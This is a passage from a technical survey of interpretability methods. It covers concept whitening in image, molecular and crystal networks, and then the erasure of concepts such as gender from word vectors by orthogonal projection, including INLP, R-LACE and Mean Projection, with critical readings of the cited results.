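Purity was much lower at the second layer of ResNet18, at 0.757 for "person", for example. So nothing in the early layers closely matches concepts such as "person" or "bed", and the rotation uses the best substitute available. The images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis had pale objects on blue backgrounds, those on the "bed" axis had warm colours, and those on the "person" axis had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but the order reversed in later layers.

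Chen and colleagues also covered patches of 32 × 32 pixels to find which part of an image contributed most to an activation. At the 12th layer, the "horse" axis responded to shapes like horses' legs and the "person" axis mainly to hands and faces. By the 16th layer, the "horse" axis responded to the horse's body.

Each network had only one layer replaced, so the results at different depths come from separately trained networks and don't show how a concept develops inside one network. The features that stand in for a concept also depend on how the layer reduces a feature map to one number. With the average over the map, the second-layer "person" axis picked out dense textures. With the maximum, the "bed" axis seemed to pick out boundaries between colours instead of warm colours.

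When the main dataset had no images of a concept, that concept's axis responded to things that looked similar, such as tents for "umbrella", and slats and wooden textures for "bench".

### Traces of a concept on other axes

Other axes can still carry information about airplanes even when the "airplane" axis is pure, because whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated axes can still be dependent. For example, suppose that on an unlabelled axis each airplane scores +2 or −2 at random, with equal probability, and all other images score close to 0. This axis is uncorrelated with the "airplane" axis, and its AUC for airplanes is 0.5. But its square identifies airplanes perfectly, and the later layers of a network can easily compute something like a square.

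Feature maps can also carry information about other concepts. Purity is calculated from one number per image, but the next layer receives a whole map for each axis. Mahinpei and colleagues picked a run in which both aligned axes had an AUC above 0.9 and the layer passed the other checks from the 2020 paper, with lower correlations and lower cosines between concepts. They then trained a small convolutional network to recognise 1s, 2s and 3s from the map of a single axis. It predicted each digit with over 95% accuracy from any of the eight axes, including those aligned with a different digit or with none.

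Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, because each digit makes up about a sixth of the images. The leak is real, but smaller than the 95% accuracy makes it seem. The original network also reduced each map to a single number before its final prediction, so it could not have used everything the checking network found. This limit does not apply when concept whitening is in a middle layer, because the convolutions that follow receive the full maps.

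Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) developed a more systematic check in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. They train small nonlinear classifiers to predict every concept's label from each concept's representation, then compare their AUCs with those of classifiers given the true labels instead. This allows for concepts that really do occur together, since the true label of one also helps predict the other. An impurity score of 0 means the two sets of AUCs match.

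They applied the score to synthetic datasets in which they controlled every concept, and trained each method five times. Concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that learn without concept labels. Concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict the concept labels and base the final prediction on them, were the purest. For concept whitening, full feature maps were less pure than the single pooled numbers, which is consistent with the digit experiment. The score also rises when an axis predicts its own concept badly, so some of the impurity may come from poor alignment rather than leakage.

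### Whether the network uses a concept

A network can represent a concept without using it for its predictions. Chen and colleagues test for use by shuffling the activations on one axis among the test images while leaving the other axes alone. The importance of axis j is

(loss after shuffling axis j) / (original loss).

A value of 1 means that shuffling made no difference. A concept's contribution to one scene is measured using the loss for distinguishing that scene from all the others. At the 16th layer, "airplane" was important for recognising airfields, "bed" for bedrooms and "book" for libraries. Unrelated pairs, such as "airplane" and bedrooms, had values close to 1.

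This shuffling test is more trustworthy in a whitened layer than in an ordinary one. In an ordinary layer, shuffling one coordinate destroys its correlations with the others, so later layers may receive combinations of values that never occur in real images, and the loss may rise for that reason alone. Whitening removes those correlations beforehand, although shuffling still breaks any more complicated dependence between the coordinates.

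The ratio can still be a wrong measure of how much the network uses the concept. If other axes also carry the concept, the later layers can use those instead, and the ratio will be too low. It will be too high if the concept's axis also carries unrelated information, because shuffling destroys that too. A high ratio therefore shows that the network uses the axis, but not necessarily that it uses the concept.

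A pure axis can still go nearly unused. In the digit experiment, recognising a 1 and recognising a 2 are equally useful for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, and both axes had an AUC above 0.9. Yet Mahinpei and colleagues found that the final layer gave the axis for 1 a weight of 0.874 and the axis for 2 only 0.056. Presumably the network recognised 2s from some of the six unaligned axes. These weights come from a single run.

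### Skin lesions

Chen and colleagues also trained ResNet18 to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 9,058 images from a public archive. They chose "age < 20" and "size ≥ 10 mm" as the two concepts because the archive recorded both. The standard network had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 71.65%. With concept whitening, balanced accuracy was 72.26%, averaged over the layers they replaced.

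They suggest that whitening may have helped by acting as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. But they tested on a fifth of the images, about 1,800. Even if the two classes were equally common, each figure would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the gain may well be due to chance.

The "age" axis was purer than the directions from the other methods, while for "size" all the methods were about equally pure. Shuffling gave the "age" axis an importance of about 1, so the network made little or no use of it. The "size" axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis, number 76, had no label. In the ten images that scored highest on it, the regions that contributed most were usually on the border of the lesion. An irregular border is a known sign of melanoma, and Chen and colleagues note that doctors also rank the border above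 size, and size above age, in importance.

The archive has no labels for irregular borders, and Rudin told Duke Today (2020) that the method had revealed a shortcoming in the dataset. Suggesting what to label next is a good use of the layer, but the result is weak evidence about the network. The interpretation is based on viewing ten images and comparing them with the top images for six other axes, and nobody could compute the purity of axis 76 without border labels. The alignment objective also lets the unlabelled axes rotate among themselves, so another training run might spread the same information over several axes.

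Concept whitening reduced performance more in a later test on skin lesions. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, trained networks on two skin-lesion datasets, with 12 concepts for one and 22 for the other. On the first, with 827 images, plain concept whitening reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 89.48% to 86.50%, averaged over three runs. That drop is several times the standard deviation between runs (0.40 to 0.46 points), but the test set had only about 124 images. On the second, with 3,230 images, the AUC fell from 80.85% to 79.49%, a drop of about twice the standard deviation.

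Hou and colleagues argue that the original experiments were easier in two ways. Most scenes had one concept closely tied to the right answer, such as an airplane on an airfield, and the concept images were crops of single objects. A picture of a lesion usually shows several concepts, and its labels apply to the whole image. When they restricted the alignment step to the parts of each image most relevant to the concept, the diagnostic AUC recovered to 88.60% and 80.47%. That fits their explanation, but they had less reason to tune plain concept whitening because it was the baseline for their method.

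## Concept whitening for correlated concepts and other networks

In the conclusion of their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that concept whitening's complete decorrelation may be too strict, because some concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky", often occur together. They suggested grouping the axes by topic, so that axes within a topic could be correlated while axes for different topics stayed uncorrelated. Each topic would then have a subspace (all the combinations of its axes) at right angles to the subspaces of the other topics.

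A short calculation, not from their paper, shows the effect of letting the axes meet at any angle. In the earlier example of two concepts 60 degrees apart, perpendicular axes gave an average image an activation of 0.26 on the wrong axis. If each axis pointed straight at its own concept, that activation would rise to 0.5, and activations on the two axes would have a correlation of 0.5 over the dataset. If each axis were instead perpendicular to the other concept, the activation would be 0.87 on the right axis and 0 on the wrong one, with a correlation of −0.5. Relaxing the right angles therefore reduces false activations only if each axis turns away from the other's concept.

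### Subspaces with free axes

Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, adopt subspaces but keep all the axes perpendicular. The developer chooses some broad concepts, such as "beak" and "tail", and assigns several axes to each. Some axes have a label, such as "long beak" or "short beak", and a set of images that show it. Others are free, so they belong to "beak" but have no more specific label. With free axes, the developer can use an image that clearly shows a beak even if nobody has recorded what kind.

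The whitening step is the same as before. The rotation now maximises

L_sub + λL_high, subject to QᵀQ = I.

L_sub is the original alignment objective, applied to the labelled sub-concepts. L_high uses the images that have only a broad label. If such an image has the whitened representation x and its broad concept has the set of axes S, its contribution is

max over j in S of qⱼᵀx,

which is its highest activation on any axis in the set. The number λ sets the weight of these images relative to the labelled ones.

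Barton and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Suppose an image of a bird with a blue nape (the back of the neck) has activations of 0.1 on the "red nape" axis, 0.2 on the "white nape" axis and 0.3 on a free axis. The free axis has the highest activation, so the update turns only that axis towards the image. Other images of blue napes then activate the free axis more strongly too, and it gradually comes to represent blue napes.

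This procedure resembles clustering. Barton and colleagues' objective reduces the feature map to a single vector before the rotation, so once every image has a winning axis, the objective is linear in Q and the singular value decomposition gives the exact best rotation. Alternating between choosing winners and solving for Q would never lower the objective, similar to k-means, but the result could depend on the starting axes. Barton and colleagues instead use gradient steps with the Cayley transform.

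The method does not solve the problem of correlated concepts in the way Chen and colleagues proposed. Its output still has an identity covariance matrix, so two labelled sub-concepts 60 degrees apart still get axes at right angles. The objective also rewards beak images' activation on a beak axis without penalising their activation on a tail axis, so whether information about beaks stays in the beak subspace has to be tested experimentally.

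Barton and colleagues tested the free axes on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs with labelled body parts. They gave the "nape colour" subspace labelled images of black, green, red and white napes, along with images of blue napes that had only the broad label. With the layer at the seventh of eight possible positions in ResNet18, the eight images that scored highest on the free axis shared a colouring that none of the labels covered. Barton and colleagues conclude that the free axis had isolated the blue napes.

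Eight images are limited evidence for this. The dataset labels blue napes, so measuring the free axis's AUC for them would have been a stronger test. The labelled axes also produced errors. For example, several of the top images for "green nape" showed green leaves behind the bird.

### Purer axes and the cost in accuracy

Barton and colleagues trained a separate ResNet18 for each position of the layer. On the larger set of bird concepts, with nine broad concepts and 36 sub-concepts, average purity at the seventh position was 0.822 with the new method and 0.670 with plain concept whitening. On everyday objects from MS COCO, the new method's advantage was largest at the first position and mostly disappeared at deeper ones. They attribute the difference between the bird and COCO results to the concepts, since napes, throats and bellies are next to each other and easy to confuse, while plain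 concept whitening already separates animals from food and sports equipment.

Some of the gain may come from additional data, because plain concept whitening received only the labelled sub-concepts. The size of the gain is also uncertain. For the same network, position and concept set, Barton and colleagues report a purity of 0.822 and an AUC of 0.616 for picking out a sub-concept from all the others. By their description, both values measure the same thing, but they do not explain why the values differ.

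They also use that lower figure as the baseline for a second result. When they compared each sub-concept only with others in the same broad concept, the AUC was 0.865, which they describe as an improvement of roughly 40%. The improvement over 0.822 would be about 5%. Some improvement is plausible, since an axis for red napes may also respond to red throats, and this comparison excludes red throats.

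Chen and colleagues claimed in 2020 that the layer could go anywhere in a network "without hurting predictive performance". Newer results from a group that again includes Rudin are less favourable. Compared with the original networks, accuracy fell by less than 2% in most settings and by less than 5% in all of them. The losses were smallest with the layer in the third or fourth position, and larger in the fifth for birds and the eighth for scenes.

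This creates a conflict for scene recognition, because the eighth position also gave the purest axes. Barton and colleagues tested four architectures, each with the layer at the position that gave the best validation accuracy. ResNet50 and DenseNet161 improved slightly on birds, and the other losses were below 2%. Choosing the best position makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it would be for a developer who needs concepts at a particular depth. The 2020 claim is roughly right for a few concepts at a well-chosen layer, but too strong as a claim about every layer.

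### Concepts arranged in a tree

Concepts can also be correlated because one is a kind of another, as a Melrose is a kind of apple. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) arranges 21 agricultural concepts in a tree and changes the training in two ways.

The first change is to the alignment objective, which now also rewards images of a parent concept for activating the axes of its children. If parent p has N children, the term for child c becomes

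q_cᵀ(m_c + m_p/N),

where m_c and m_p are the average whitened representations of the two concepts. Each child's axis therefore turns partly towards the parent's average image. The axes must still be perpendicular, so the axes for three kinds of apple can't all point at the average apple.

The second change is an additional loss based on distances between representations. It penalises two images of sibling concepts, such as two kinds of apple, if they are closer than a set margin. Cousins are concepts whose parents are siblings, and the loss also penalises an image unless it is closer to a sibling concept's images than to a cousin's by at least a second margin. Rotations preserve distances, so changing Q cannot reduce this loss. The network has to learn different representations, so the concept images affect the earlier layers, which they never do in plain concept whitening.

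The evidence that this helps is mostly visual. With plain concept whitening, the five images that scored highest on the "Apple-Melrose" axis at the fourth layer were all weeds, while the tree version mostly found images of the right concepts. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, the three kinds of apple formed a group only with the tree version. Dai and colleagues do not report concept AUCs that would show how general these improvements are.

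Classification accuracy with ResNet50 was 69.25% for plain concept whitening, 69.30% with the new objective and 69.49% with both changes. Each figure is an average over five runs with a reported spread of more than three points, so the differences mean little. The comparison did not include a network without whitening, so it does not show whether whitening itself reduced accuracy.

### Masks for images with several concepts

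Concepts that appear in the same image cause a different problem, because averaging over the whole image mixes them. In their skin-lesion work, Hou and colleagues left the whitening layer unchanged but changed which parts of an image the alignment step uses. They first trained a separate network to predict the concepts, using labels for whole images. Its final layer has one weight vector per concept. The inner product of that vector with the representation at each position gives a map of where the concept seems to be. They scaled the map from 0 to 1 and kept only the positions above 0.5.

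The contribution of an image to concept k is then

qₖᵀ × average over positions of (mask × whitened representation),

where the mask is 1 at the positions they kept and 0 elsewhere. Because the masks are fixed and the pooling is a plain average, one singular value decomposition would solve this problem exactly for given representations.

The masks improved diagnosis, but an ablation on the first dataset, in which Hou and colleagues replaced them with simpler ones, suggests that finding the right region is only part of the reason:

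| Mask in the alignment step | AUC for diagnosis (%) | Average AUC for concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.96 | 74.79 |
| Random | 87.78 | 75.93 |
| Whole lesion | 87.94 | 75.55 |
| Concept region | 88.60 | 77.40 |

Random masks gave half the gain in diagnosis and more than two fifths of the gain in detecting concepts. Hou and colleagues suggest that random masks act as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Like Chen and colleagues, they leave a softer orthogonality constraint to future work.

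### Comparison with concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which base their final answer on predicted concepts, are the main alternative for building named concepts into a network. Barton and colleagues compared the purity of such a model with that of their own method, modifying the same layer of ResNet18 in both.

| Concept set | Concept bottleneck | Multi-granularity concept whitening |
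|---|---|---|
| Birds, 9 sub-concepts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Birds, 36 sub-concepts | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Objects, 20 sub-concepts | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Objects, 38 sub-concepts | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Not every version of concept whitening has this advantage. On the larger bird dataset, the plain version's purity was 0.670, well below the bottleneck model's 0.77.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that bottleneck models were purer than plain concept whitening, but their purity score also reflects leakage between concepts, which the AUC does not. Multi-granularity concept whitening could therefore rank concepts better and still leak more information about other concepts. Barton and colleagues did not measure leakage.

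Concept whitening has done better than concept bottlenecks on the main task. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the best method with a concept bottleneck reached a diagnostic AUC of 84.11% on the first skin-lesion dataset and 75.89% on the second, 2.4 and 3.6 points below plain concept whitening.

This is probably because a strict bottleneck passes on only the concept predictions and discards anything the concepts do not cover. A concept-whitening layer also passes on all its unlabelled axes. The later layers can use the information in those axes, but they can also reach a diagnosis with little use of the named concepts. A developer who needs every decision to depend on named concepts has reason to prefer the bottleneck despite its lower accuracy.

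### Molecules

Researchers have also applied concept whitening beyond images, mainly to graph neural networks. The input to these networks is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates every node's representation using those of its neighbours, and a later step combines the node representations into one for the whole graph.

Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, used graph networks to predict molecular properties. Their concepts were molecular descriptors, numbers that chemists calculate from a molecule's structure. They replaced the normalisation layers of trained networks with concept-whitening layers, and tested three types of graph network on several datasets from the MoleculeNet benchmark.

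The alignment step needs to reduce many activations to one, as it does with feature maps. Proietti and colleagues added two methods based on top-k pooling, which keeps only the k highest-scoring nodes. This suits properties that depend on a small part of a molecule.

Proietti and colleagues report that concept whitening improved both classification performance and interpretability. To find which atoms were responsible for a concept's activation, they used GNNExplainer, a separate method that searches for the most important parts of a graph after training. They warn that such after-the-fact explanations can misrepresent a network. The concept axis is part of the model's computation, but GNNExplainer only approximates which atoms activated it.

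### Delafossite crystals

In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) adapted the molecular code to crystals. Delafossites contain two metals, A and B, and an element C such as oxygen or sulphur. Their layers can stack in three ways, and the first task was to identify the stacking in 33,520 simulated structures. The concepts were three angles formed by neighbouring A, B and C atoms.

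Accuracy was 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalisation. Joseph and colleagues argue that the whitened network is more robust. When they added extreme noise to the concept values during training, its accuracy fell to about 72%, compared with 68% for the network with batch normalisation. With half of the data, the accuracies were about 84% and 79%, respectively.

However, the network with batch normalisation reached 82% accuracy with 1% of the data and 79% with 50%. More data should not reduce accuracy, so differences of a few points may just be variation between training runs. Even the larger gaps would need repeated runs to confirm.

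The second task was to classify crystals as non-magnetic, ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic. Joseph and colleagues used nine concepts, including the number of electrons in the outer d shells of A and B and the strength of the magnetic coupling between neighbouring atoms. The network reached 82.6% accuracy, but between 73% and 91% of the crystals were non-magnetic, depending on the stacking. If the test set had a similar mix, always answering "non-magnetic" would have been right at least 73% of the time. Joseph and colleagues give no batch-normalisation result for this task.

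These concepts are quantities, so the AUC doesn't apply directly. Joseph and colleagues instead report R², the share of a concept's variation that a coordinate of the representation can account for. R² was about 0.6 for the d-shell electrons and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best of the coupling strengths.

The higher figure is less impressive because the network already receives each atom's number of d electrons as an input. Joseph and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting for these concepts, which did not map consistently onto the atoms. The coupling strengths are a better test because they are not inputs, so the network has to infer them from the structure. A single coordinate explained less than half of the variation in each coupling strength, as measured by R².

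### Transformers and language models

*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) describes the use of concept whitening in a network that infers an agent's intent from belief states, which are vectors that another network computes from observations over time. Each concept is a possible reason for an intent, and its examples are the belief states from moments when that reason applies. The alternating training is otherwise the same as for images.

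No one seems to have published a concept-whitening layer for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Barton and colleagues list vision transformers and multimodal models as future work, and Dai and colleagues suggest that their concept tree could be applied to language.

One obstacle is that transformers typically use layer normalisation, which standardises each token's coordinates separately. Replacing it with a concept-whitening layer would introduce batch statistics that the network didn't previously use. Proietti and colleagues tested this kind of replacement in graph networks, so it is possible in principle.

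Large representations are also harder to whiten. A representation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct covariances. A batch of text can provide many tokens for estimating them, but neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. The iterative approximation would also need more steps, because after five steps a direction with an average share of the total variance would have a variance of only 0.014 instead of 1.

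Researchers use whitening to analyse language models. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) examines a theory in which the directions for concepts that can vary independently become perpendicular after a particular whitening. The whitening matrix is computed from the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token, so it needs no concept labels and leaves the model unchanged. The paper tested whether this whitening makes it easier to match representations across languages. In a controlled comparison over 17 models and four language pairs, the directions from the theory gave no measurable improvement. This result is evidence against one use of whitening in language models, but the paper did not test a layer that learns concept axes during training.

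## Removing a direction by orthogonal projection

Concept whitening keeps every concept in the representation and gives the named ones their own axes. To delete a concept, most methods use the orthogonal projection introduced earlier, with a unit vector u:

z' = z − (uᵀz)u.

Projecting out a unit vector u reduces the squared distance between two representations z and w by exactly (uᵀ(z − w))², so representations that differ only in directions orthogonal to u stay the same distance apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses orthogonal projection to preserve the distances between representations as much as possible.

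Applying the formula once for each of two directions deletes both only if they are perpendicular. Suppose u and v are 60 degrees apart and z has a component of 2 along each. Deleting u lowers the component along v from 2 to 1. Deleting v then changes the component along u from 0 to −0.5. Deleting an orthonormal basis instead, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as u and v, removes both directions. The first basis vector is u itself, and the second is what remains of v after deleting u, rescaled to length one.

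Deleting k directions leaves representations that still have d coordinates but lie in a subspace of d − k dimensions. Representations that differed only in the deleted components become identical.

### Which direction to delete

The formula works for any u, but most choices leave the concept detectable. In the running example, the mean difference points along (1, 0) and the best probe along (5, −4). The table shows how much of the label's variance a linear fit can explain after deleting each direction, and how far the deletion moves a representation. The figures are calculated from the running example, not taken from any paper.

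| Deleted direction | Label variance still explained | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0 |
| (1, 1), the direction of greatest variance | 50.0% | 9.0 |
| (0, 1), the second coordinate | 20.0% | 5.0 |
| (5, −4), the best probe | 4.4% | 1.1 |
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 0% | 5.0 |

Deleting the mean difference direction leaves only z₂, which has the same average for both labels, so no linear information about the label remains. Deleting the probe direction instead moves the average of the inputs labelled +1 from (1, 0) to (16/41, 20/41), and the average of those labelled −1 to (−16/41, −20/41). These averages still differ, so a new probe can use the difference to predict the label. A second projection would remove the difference, but with only two dimensions it would delete everything, including the part of z₂ that is unrelated to the label.

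The probe direction fails because the probe is built to detect the concept and uses z₂ only to cancel noise. In general, a single orthogonal projection makes the two class means equal only if u is parallel to the difference between them. The probe weights are parallel to that difference only when it is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is always the case after whitening.

The advantage of deleting the probe direction is that it changes the data much less (1.1 against 5.0). An oblique projection, explained in the next section, can remove all linear information about the concept with a smaller change.

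### Gender in word vectors

Some of the early work on removing directions used word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles. In such vectors, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". The researchers generated 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he" and showed each pair to ten crowd workers. For 29 of the pairs, at least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype.

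To find a gender direction, they took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words can have several senses ("man" can be an exclamation). They therefore used the first principal component of the differences, the single direction that best fits them all, which accounted for most of their variance.

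Their main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, neutralising, applies the projection formula to words that should have no gender, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length one. Words such as "mother" keep their gender component. The second, equalising, gives both words in a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same vector outside the gender direction, based on their average, and places them symmetrically along that direction. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally far from both.

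Equalising also removes differences unrelated to stereotypes. For example, "grandfather" can mean exempting an existing business from a new rule, a meaning "grandmother" lacks, and equalising the two words removes this difference. For such cases, Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version, with a setting that controls the balance between removing gender and staying close to the original vectors.

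They also used projection to measure indirect bias. The vector for "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". Deleting the gender direction and rescaling both vectors reduced the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" by 67%, which suggests that most of the similarity came from gender.

The method's weakness is that its direction depends on ten hand-picked pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) tested these pairs on another set of word vectors (GloVe). It labelled the 7,500 words with the largest component in the "he" direction as male-biased and the 7,500 with the largest in the "she" direction as female-biased. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After it deleted all ten pair differences, a linear classifier was still right 80.7% of the time.

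The ten directions included the difference between "he" and "she", which had defined the labels, so the classifier must have used other coordinates that were correlated with it. If the vectors were normally distributed with covariance Σ, selecting words by their component along u would produce a mean difference parallel to Σu rather than u. The direction that defines a label can therefore be the wrong one to delete.

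### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed learning the directions from labelled data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the data onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. That classifier can no longer predict the concept, but a new one trained on the projected data may still do so. INLP therefore repeats both steps until a new classifier's accuracy is close to guessing. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the steps combine into a single orthogonal projection.

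On the word vectors, 35 steps reduced linear accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ten steps reduced it to 54.4%, while removing the ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%. Each step also deletes one dimension when there are two classes. The classifiers in this experiment had a third class of neutral words and a weight vector for each class, so each step could delete up to three dimensions, and 35 steps could delete up to 105 of the 300.

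A concept can also be undetectable across a whole dataset but detectable within part of it. For example, a classifier might fail to predict gender from biographies in general but succeed on those of nurses. For this reason, when Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to biographies, they trained each classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. They used 300 classifiers for representations from the language model BERT.

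The number of steps does not measure how many directions a concept occupies, although the researchers took the many steps as evidence that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. In the running example, the concept shifts the average along just one direction, yet deleting probe directions takes two steps.

A short derivation, not from their paper, gives the number of steps for a simplified version of INLP that fits each classifier by least squares. After k steps, the deleted directions span the same space as

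Σ⁻¹Δμ, Σ⁻²Δμ, …, Σ⁻ᵏΔμ.

Removal is complete once this space contains the mean difference Δμ. The number of steps required equals the number of distinct variances among the eigenvectors of Σ along which Δμ has a component. In the running example these variances are 9 and 1, so removal takes two steps. If a 300-dimensional representation had 300 distinct variances and Δμ had a component along every eigenvector, complete removal would take 300 steps and delete all 300 dimensions.

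In practice, accuracy gets close to chance much earlier, because each step shrinks the difference between the class averages. The exact count does not apply to INLP, which uses support vector machines or logistic regression. INLP needs extra steps for the same reason, though, because these classifiers are also built for detection and their weights generally differ from the mean difference.

### Choosing the projection against an adversary

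INLP asks which direction best predicts the concept, but the aim is to find the direction whose deletion most harms prediction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, wrote this aim down as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions:

minimise over θ, maximise over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPzₙ),

where yₙ is the label of example n and ℓ is the predictor's loss. The predictor tries to make the loss small and the projection tries to make it large.

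When ℓ is the squared error, deleting the single direction Xᵀy solves the game exactly, where the rows of X are the representations and y lists the labels. INLP with the same loss first deletes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. For two classes and centred data, Xᵀy is parallel to the mean difference. In the running example, the two formulas give the directions (1, 0) and (5, −4).

Logistic regression has no such formula, and the search is difficult because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore search a larger set, the symmetric matrices with a fixed trace and all eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, R-LACE, takes a gradient step for the predictor and one for the matrix, then replaces the matrix with the nearest member of the set.

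On the GloVe vectors, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50% by deleting one direction, whereas INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20. The gap was larger for BERT's representations of biographies, which were first reduced to 300 dimensions. Deleting one R-LACE direction lowered gender-prediction accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Deleting one INLP direction left it at 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 directions to match R-LACE.

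These results contradict the 2020 conclusion that gender occupies dozens of directions, at least for information that a linear classifier can use. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), however, a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure.

The 2022 experiments also tested deleting up to ten principal components of Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs, which had no significant effect on accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier drop to 80.7%, because ten components of ten differences span essentially the same space as the differences. In both cases, the hand-picked pairs missed much of the information a linear classifier could use.

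### One mean projection against 35 steps

The exact solution for squared error suggests a much simpler method: delete the mean difference, with no further steps. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this Mean Projection. For n classes it deletes n − 1 directions. Their argument for it is geometric. The mean uses every point, whereas a support vector machine sets its boundary using only the nearest points, so deleting the direction it finds may remove the separation near the boundary but leave most points separable. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, covered in the next section, shows that equal class means are enough to prevent linear classifiers from predicting the class under a wide range of losses.

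Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared Mean Projection with INLP by repeating the GloVe experiments from the INLP paper. With two classes, one mean projection reduced linear accuracy to 50.6%, which INLP took 14 steps to reach. They then compared the side effects of Mean Projection with those of all 35 INLP steps. For 40 random words and 22 given names, they checked how many of each word's three nearest neighbours had changed. They also used SimLex-999, which measures how well similarities between vectors agree with human judgements, and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether male and female names are closer to stereotypically matching words. A WEAT score of 0 means no association.

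| Measure | One mean projection | 35 INLP steps |
|---|---|---|
| Changed neighbours, random words (of 120) | 8 | 43 |
| Changed neighbours, given names (of 66) | 24 | 56 |
| SimLex-999 (0.373 before deletion) | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, mathematics and art | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and art | 0.110 | −0.310 |

The mean projection disturbed the neighbours far less. For given names, 14 of its 24 replacements were other given names, whereas 46 of INLP's 56 were not regularly spelled names at all. But INLP did better on SimLex-999 and on two of the three association tests. On the third it overshot and produced an association in the opposite direction. (The SimLex-999 score for the mean projection is uncertain, as the paper's summary table gives 0.373 instead of 0.385.)

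Deleting random directions after one mean projection can raise scores about as much as INLP does, so INLP's better scores may not come from its later steps removing subtler traces of gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by choosing directions at random, with higher-variance directions more likely to be chosen. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average SimLex-999 score of 0.478 over 500 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50 that includes INLP's score. Using 35 random projections and no targeted ones raised the score to 0.447, achieving nearly two thirds of INLP's improvement. INLP's score rose mainly between the 8th and 14th steps, when linear accuracy was already close to chance.

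So most of the improvement seems to come from deleting dimensions in general. Presumably the random deletions make the cloud of word vectors less elongated, which makes cosine a better measure of similarity.

The association tests gave a similar result. Adding random projections to the mean projection matched INLP on average for career and family, did slightly worse for mathematics and gave a score close to zero for science. The one difference was that random projections alone tended to increase the associations slightly, so these scores depend on deleting gender first.

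The mean projection is clearly better for a researcher who deletes gender to test whether a network uses it, because INLP's 35 steps changed more than a third of the random words' neighbours. This matters less to someone who only wants better word similarities, but that person has no reason to call the extra steps gender removal.

The mean, however, is sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine of ten words in one class lie at 1 on some axis and the tenth at −9, while all ten words in the other class lie at 0. Both classes average 0, so Mean Projection does not remove this axis. A least-squares classifier would find no signal on it either, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 words correctly.

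Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that replaces each mean with a Tukey median, a central point that has many data points on both sides of any flat boundary through it. They prove that every linear classifier makes at least a certain number of errors after this projection. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions, with a minimum of only 25 errors for 7,500 words per class and 300 coordinates, though no single projection can do much better in the worst case. Exact Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in 300 dimensions, so the experiments used only the mean.

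### Concept directions that are not at right angles

Deleting one concept can also change the scores of others. If u and v are unit vectors for two concepts, the score on v after deleting u is

vᵀz' = vᵀz − (uᵀv)(uᵀz).

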